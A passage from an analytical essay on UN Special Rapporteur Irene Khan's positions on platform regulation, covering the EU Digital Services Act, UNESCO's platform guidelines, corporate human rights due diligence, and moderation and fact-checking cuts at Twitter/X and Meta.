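In December 2025 the US government went beyond criticism and barred five Europeans, including Breton, from entering the country. The others were Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and two leaders of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. The State Department accused the group of helping to enforce the Act. HateAid's leaders called the ban "an act of repression", Fortune (2025) reported. The Commission condemned the decision,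 and RTÉ noted that the fine against X earlier that month had particularly angered US officials. Four of the five ran campaigning or research groups and had no power to fine anyone. Banning them partly for urging companies and governments to act against online speech is hard to reconcile with defending free expression.

In June 2026, Khan responded that when the United States uses tariffs and sanctions against those who regulate its platforms and AI companies, freedom of expression becomes "fodder for geopolitics, a commodity for trade" (Dawn's *Freedom of expression ‘shrinking dangerously’* (2026)). At her press conference, she urged medium-sized powers and smaller countries to act together and tell the countries where these companies are based that a right cannot be "an object for tariff negotiations".

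Khan's argument applies to the European Commission as well as the US government. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States and also decides whether to fine American platforms. It could be tempted to drop a case in return for lower tariffs or to open one as retaliation, and either would harm users. Khan wanted regulators who can work without political pressure, and a separate EU agency to enforce the Act would come closer to that than the Commission does. It would also weaken the American complaint that politicians control enforcement, though probably not enough to satisfy people who object to any European rules for American companies.

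### UNESCO's guidelines and the problem of a global model

Human Rights Watch thought the Digital Services Act might inspire laws in other regions, while UNESCO set out to write a model for the whole world. According to UNESCO (2023), it began consulting in September 2022 and discussed a second draft in February 2023 at its Internet for Trust conference in Paris, which drew over 4,000 participants from 134 countries. It had received more than 10,000 comments by the time it published the final guidelines later that year.

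UNESCO's guidelines are not binding. Under their five principles, platforms should carry out human rights due diligence, follow human rights standards in design, moderation and curation, be transparent, give users information and tools, and be accountable to those they affect. UNESCO also wants platforms to have moderators for all languages, including indigenous ones, and states to set up independent regulators. Nearly all of this is in Khan's 2021 report in some form.

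ARTICLE 19 (2023) opposed the draft guidelines. Just before the conference, it urged UNESCO to reconsider formally adopting them and not to encourage states to use them when writing or amending laws. The danger is clearest in a country where the president appoints and dismisses the media regulator. The government could copy the duty to assess risks, put that regulator in charge of supervision and tell critics that it was following the United Nations. Anya Schiffrin, who took part in the conference, raised a broader doubt in *Impressions from the UNESCO "Internet for Trust" Meeting* (2023), concluding that there would probably never be a single global regulator or common set of rules able to save democracies from the harm social media does.

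UNESCO addressed part of the criticism. The draft's title referred to "regulating digital platforms", as Rappler reported, while the final title uses "governance", which includes self-regulation as well as laws. The draft also covered content that risked significant harm to democracy, a phrase almost any government could use against its opponents. The final text refers instead to content that international human rights law allows states to restrict. This is an improvement, and is narrower on this point than the EU act's term "civic discourse".

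Khan was at the Paris conference, according to UNRIC's *We need an Internet for Trust*, but there is little public record of her views on the guidelines. Her general position suggests she would have welcomed the principles and worried about who would apply them. She had already seen governments cite an earlier model, Germany's NetzDG, in support of much harsher laws.

Khan's requirement that regulators be independent answers ARTICLE 19 in principle, since a law supervised by the president's appointee fails it. But a government can ignore that requirement and adopt the rest of the guidelines, and neither UNESCO nor a Special Rapporteur can stop it. Khan's reasoning suggests that such a country should start with duties that leave officials little discretion, such as giving users reasons for removals and publishing advertising archives. It should not impose a vague duty to reduce risks to public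 debate until an independent regulator can supervise it.

Khan also praised a South African arrangement that looks quite different from the EU's. The country's electoral commission and Media Monitoring Africa, a non-governmental organisation, set up a portal where anyone can report online harms during elections. Independent experts assess the complaints and advise on what to do, people can appeal, and the public can read the archive of complaints. The experts judge content, so this is not purely process-based regulation, but they advise openly instead of issuing secret orders. The arrangement depends on an electoral commission independent of the government, which many of the countries that worried ARTICLE 19 lack.

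## What Khan asked of companies, and the case of Twitter under Elon Musk

Where no independent regulator exists, users depend largely on what a company chooses to do. Khan therefore made demands of companies without waiting for legislation. In 2021 she called the largest platforms' measures against false information "generally positive" but insufficient without a review of their business model.

### Due diligence before an election

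Her central demand was human rights due diligence. Suppose a platform wants to change its recommender system ten weeks before a national vote. The new version favours posts that are likely to attract comments, and in trials people spend 4% longer on the site. Under the recommendations Khan made in 2021 and 2025, the company would go through roughly six steps:

1. Assess. Staff run the old and new rankings side by side on test accounts, in every major language of the country. They check whether false voting information or threats against candidates gain reach, and whether ordinary criticism of the government loses it.
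2. Consult. The company discusses the results with the electoral commission, journalists and groups that the change could hurt. In 2025 Khan also asked for "stress tests", in which platforms, authorities and civil society rehearse election emergencies. Large platforms had held such exercises with national regulators before Germany's 2025 election.
3. Mitigate. The company postpones the change until after the vote, gives comments less weight, or hires reviewers who know the country.
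4. Publish. It explains what it found and what it decided.
5. Remedy. It gives people a way to complain about harm and have it put right.
6. Reassess. It checks the effects after the vote, since Khan wanted assessments both before and after elections.

The fifth step is the hardest. People can see when a platform deletes their post, but a ranking change reduces the audiences of thousands of people without any of them knowing. A candidate whose audience halves cannot tell whether the algorithm or her speeches caused it, and she has no decision about a particular post to appeal against.

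Khan also did not say how much harm should stop a launch. If the assessment shows that threats against women candidates would reach 10% more people, the company has to weigh that harm against its profit from the extra time users spend on the site. Publishing the assessment would let outsiders dispute the company's judgement, though it would not settle the question.

### What companies should disclose

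Khan considered secrecy and poor access to data major failings across almost all her concerns about disinformation. Her demands were fairly specific:

| Subject | What Khan wanted | What she found in 2021 or 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | The main factors in the ranking, a diversity of views by default, and settings that users can change | Too little public information to understand what the algorithms promote |
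| Advertisements | Who is behind each one, the targeting criteria, the actual reach and the amount spent | Limited archives and optional checks on political advertisers |
| Moderation | Figures for each type of action against disinformation, and for appeals | Facebook counted the fake accounts it removed but not the posts it labelled |
| Reach | Shares and views of disinformation, and complaints about it | No data |
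| Government requests | The requests, the company's replies, and any deals to promote official messages | Some disclosure, but no consistent practice |
| Research | Usable data for independent researchers | Access that companies had restricted or made too expensive |

Without such data, outsiders can often see an outcome but not explain it. Before Germany's 2025 election, the campaign group Global Witness found that 78% of the political content TikTok recommended, and 64% on X, supported the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland, which was polling below 25%. Khan cited this as an example of algorithms amplifying extreme views. She may be right, but the party's supporters may also have posted more than their rivals, or made videos that more people watched to the end. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which posts the algorithm could have recommended but did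 not.

Access to platform data has become worse in some respects. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to study political posts, and its replacement effectively excluded journalists and independent researchers. Companies have a legitimate concern about users' privacy when they hand over data. In 2021 Khan suggested differential privacy, a technique that adds small random errors to statistics so that nobody can pick out an individual. It works better for studying millions of users than for investigating forty accounts that may be working together.

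Viet Nam is the clearest example of why companies should disclose government requests. Khan cited a press report that Facebook agreed in April 2020 to censor much more "anti-State" content after the authorities took its servers offline and made the site unusable for seven weeks. If Facebook had published the demand, Vietnamese users would have known why posts were disappearing, though this would not have restored the servers.

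Khan also wanted people to see political advertisements only if they opted in. Political advertisers spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta during the 2024 US election cycle, a small part of what the two companies earn. An opt-in rule would leave most of the advertising business intact, including the user tracking that makes targeting possible. Khan did not say what should replace that business model.

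### Vague rules, filters and neglected languages

In 2021, a user who wanted to know a platform's rules on false information had to search its community standards, help centres, newsroom posts and statements by executives. Khan complained that even then, the definitions often did not specify what kind of harm, or how likely a harm, would lead to removal. She was also concerned about bans on "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which target networks of accounts that mislead people about who runs them. Activists campaigning from many accounts can look like these networks, and they seemed to have no way to appeal.

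Automated filters make such mistakes more common because they miss context. By 2025 Khan was blaming them for some of the excessive removal of political posts. Filters can also leave harmful posts up. She cited complaints that platforms overlooked gender-based violence against Black and Asian-American women while over-moderating the same women's posts.

To strengthen appeals, Khan suggested that companies explore social media councils, bodies with outside members that could advise a whole industry and hear appeals from several companies. Such a council would be particularly useful to small platforms that cannot afford an equivalent of Meta's Oversight Board.

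In 2021, her complaint about unequal investment relied largely on submissions by civil society groups, and she treated a whistle-blower's account of deliberate neglect in poorer markets as unconfirmed. Her 2025 report had firmer examples. Meta, Google and X did not appear to have put safeguards in place for Jordan's September 2024 election or to have invested enough in Arabic-speaking experts. All three reportedly resisted requests for data from South Africa's electoral commission. Better rules would not solve this problem, because a company has little commercial reason to hire reviewers for a language in which it sells few advertisements.

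In her 2022 report on armed conflict, Khan called access to information a "survival right", since a false post about a safe road can send a family towards the fighting. She asked social media companies to align their policies with human rights standards and apply them consistently worldwide. She wrote that online activists in Ethiopia had used Facebook to incite killings. But people also used the platforms to find their relatives and get help, so she did not treat shutting them down as a solution. She defined "hate speech" in the report to cover only incitement, not every bitter remark about the enemy.

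### "Expected" or "obliged"?

Khan was inconsistent in her 2021 report about whether companies must respect human rights. She wrote in the body of the report that they do not have the same obligations as states but are "expected" to respect human rights, and in her conclusions that they are "obliged to respect human rights under international human rights law". The first version is more accurate, since the Covenant binds only states and Khan cited no treaty for the second.

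Khan used both words again in 2025, first repeating "expected" and later writing that platforms are "obliged" to assess how complying with a government's takedown request would affect human rights. Read charitably, "obliged" refers to a duty that states should create, since she also told states to make companies respect rights. The Digital Services Act has made part of that duty law in the European Union, but elsewhere users cannot enforce the protection that the word implies.

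A voluntary standard still has some value, because employees can cite it when they argue against a launch, and critics can measure the company against its own promise. But a new owner can dismiss the employees who would cite it.

### Twitter after the purchase

Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and said he had "no choice" about laying off much of the staff, as Glozer, Godwin and Mota recount. He dismissed the entire human rights team, the accessibility team and the team working to reduce bias and harm, according to Human Rights Watch's *Musk Chaos Raises Serious Rights Concerns Over Twitter* (2022). Key staff responsible for privacy, information security and user safety soon resigned. Twitter had lost many of the people who could have assessed his next changes, and the Guiding Principles could not compel him to replace them.

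Several UN figures objected, but the best-known statements came from people other than Khan. Readers could easily mistake these for hers because she was the UN's expert on free expression.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote an open letter to Musk about a week after the takeover. Unlike Khan, he is a UN official. He said the layoffs were not an "encouraging start", Swissinfo reported. He asked Musk to protect free speech, report openly on government requests that infringed it, and keep barring hatred that incites discrimination or violence. Scoop's *UN Human Rights Chief Türk Issues Open Letter To Twitter’s Elon Musk* also lists requests for continued access to Twitter's data, protection of privacy, and expertise in languages other than English. Khan had made most of these demands in 2021.

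Khan was not among the 25 independent UN experts who issued a statement about racism on social media on 6 January 2023, according to the full list of signatories in Osservatorio Antisemitismo's *La libertà di parola non è libertà di diffondere l’odio razziale* (2023). The signatories included the working group on business and human rights and the Special Rapporteur on racism. Khan gave no public reason for not signing, and her absence does not show that she disagreed.

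The experts' main evidence came from the Network Contagion Research Institute, linked to Rutgers University. The institute found that soon after the takeover, use of a racist slur against Black people on Twitter rose within 12 hours by almost 500% compared with the previous average. UN News' *‘Urgent need’ for more accountability from social media giants* reported that Twitter attributed the rise to a trolling campaign and said it had no place for hatred.

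Both accounts could be true. People may have flooded the site with the slur to find out what its new owner would tolerate. Twelve hours is too short a period to establish a lasting change, and a count of posts does not show how many people saw them or how fast Twitter removed them. The figure supports the experts' concern about Twitter's readiness for an attack better than it supports any conclusion about Musk's moderation policy.

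In December 2022 Twitter suspended several journalists, whom Musk accused of revealing his location. UN spokesman Stéphane Dujarric said the suspensions set "a dangerous precedent" (The Washington Times, 2022). *USA*, a notice from the International Federation of Journalists (IFJ), quotes Musk's reply that criticising him all day was acceptable, "but doxxing my real-time location and endangering my family is not". Khan does not appear to have commented publicly on the case.

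By Khan's standards, Musk's reason was legitimate, because a platform may protect people's safety and privacy. The procedure was much weaker, because Musk owned the company, could change its rules and was himself the person complaining. A journalist who said she had only reported on the dispute needed an appeal to someone who did not answer to him. On 12 December Musk had also dissolved the Trust and Safety Council, a group of 100 outside volunteers that included people from civil and human rights organisations.

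### Did the UN ask Twitter to police lawful speech?

Khan held that states must not compel companies to remove speech that international law protects. The calls from Türk and the 25 experts did not break this rule, because neither he nor they could compel Twitter to do anything. The experts also asked companies to act on posts that "advocate hatred and constitute incitement to discrimination", wording close to that of article 20(2) of the Covenant.

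The experts' examples went beyond that request. A count of how often a slur is used includes insults, and perhaps quotations, that fall well short of incitement. The experts also complained about "content that talks of conspiracy theories", much of which is lawful. Türk's warning that free speech is no "free pass" for harmful disinformation raises the same difficulty, because states are not allowed to ban every harmful falsehood.

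Khan allowed companies more room than governments. The measures she called "generally positive" in 2021 included platforms' own bans on "false news", although she thought a state could not ban falsehood as such. She wanted those policies to be clear, narrow and open to appeal. The difference makes sense because a person can leave a website more easily than a country, and a platform cannot imprison anyone. But that reason weakens as a platform grows and leaving it means losing touch with customers, relatives or voters.

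### The retreat from moderation and fact-checking

Musk's cuts were part of a wider trend. In 2025 Khan wrote that the largest platforms had radically reduced staff and resources since 2022, with the heaviest cuts at Meta, X and Google. YouTube had relaxed its policies on claims that the 2020 US election was stolen. In early 2025 Meta decided to stop working with professional fact-checkers and adopt community notes, which users write and rate. The change was aimed at the American market, but African groups feared that it would make Meta less accountable in Africa too.

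X had used community notes first. Twitter announced an early version, called Birdwatch, in January 2021, and that year Khan listed it among the measures she considered generally positive. By 2025 she reported doubts that the method worked. These positions are compatible, since notes may be useful alongside fact-checkers without being an adequate substitute for them.

Her main objection was to how Meta made the change. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds, had found that the company did not follow its own policy of carrying out human rights due diligence before significant changes. Meta faced mainly criticism as a result, some of it from the board. Khan asked platforms that had dropped independent fact-checking, or planned to, to conduct independent assessments and publish the results. According to Media Rights Agenda, she raised the same objection to recent changes at major technology companies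 in her final report.

The companies argued that looser rules protect expression. Musk presented his purchase as part of a campaign for free speech, and Meta said in January 2025 that its systems had been removing too much harmless content. Khan's work partly supports this argument. She had complained for years about vague rules and clumsy filters, and the counts from Germany, France and Sweden suggest that most deleted comments are lawful. A company that stops deleting lawful opinions moves closer to the standard that article 19 sets for governments.

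Khan replied that incitement has no protection under international law, and that women, minorities and journalists lose their freedom of expression when threats drive them offline. This is a good argument against tolerating threats, but a less persuasive one against ending fact-checks of lawful claims, where her point about procedure is stronger. A rule that does little harm in the United States may be dangerous in a country close to civil war, and a company that changes it without an assessment does not know which is the case. The Oversight Board similarly asked Meta to examine whether relying less on automated detection could have uneven effects across the world. A company could do such an assessment properly and still decide to end fact-checking.

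Khan weakened her case by writing that X "has retreated totally from content moderation". She mentioned X's community notes in the next paragraph, and later recorded that Meta and X had taken down posts at the authorities' demand before elections in Indonesia and Türkiye. The takedowns also show that X's commitment to free speech had limits when a government objected.

### From better conduct to smaller companies

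On 30 December 2025 another UN expert, the Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders, wrote to X but received no reply. In the letter, summarised in *X Corp*, she recommended that X adopt a human rights policy and re-establish a team with human rights expertise. She also asked whether X had assessed how its moderation affected human rights defenders.

By then Khan was paying more attention to the companies' power. In October 2025 she warned the General Assembly that billions of people depended on platforms owned by a few major companies, according to the Order of Malta's *Theresa Bulfon, Diplomatic Trainee, Addressed the Third Committee on Freedom of Expression* (2025). At her June 2026 press conference, she said that a single digital company had more revenue than the GDP of some 130 countries (OHCHR, *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*). The comparison exaggerates the company's relative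 size, because revenue counts all sales while GDP counts only value added. The size of a platform's audience, which she also cited, is better evidence of its power, since it measures how many people one company's rules can affect.

Khan wanted monopolies broken up and more investment in "federated information spaces". In a federated network, many independent groups run their own servers, and users of one server can talk to users of another, as people with different email providers can. If Twitter had worked this way in 2022, someone who disliked Musk's policies could have moved to another server and stayed in touch with the same people. Musk's decisions would then have mattered less, whether or not he carried out due diligence.

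But most of what Khan asked of companies assumes that they are large. Three volunteers running a server for 2,000 people cannot test a ranking change in eight languages or publish detailed figures on every appeal. If one server tolerates incitement, the others can block it, but nobody can remove it from the whole network. Khan did not say which duties should apply to such small services. The Digital Services Act offers one approach, reserving its heaviest duties for the largest services.
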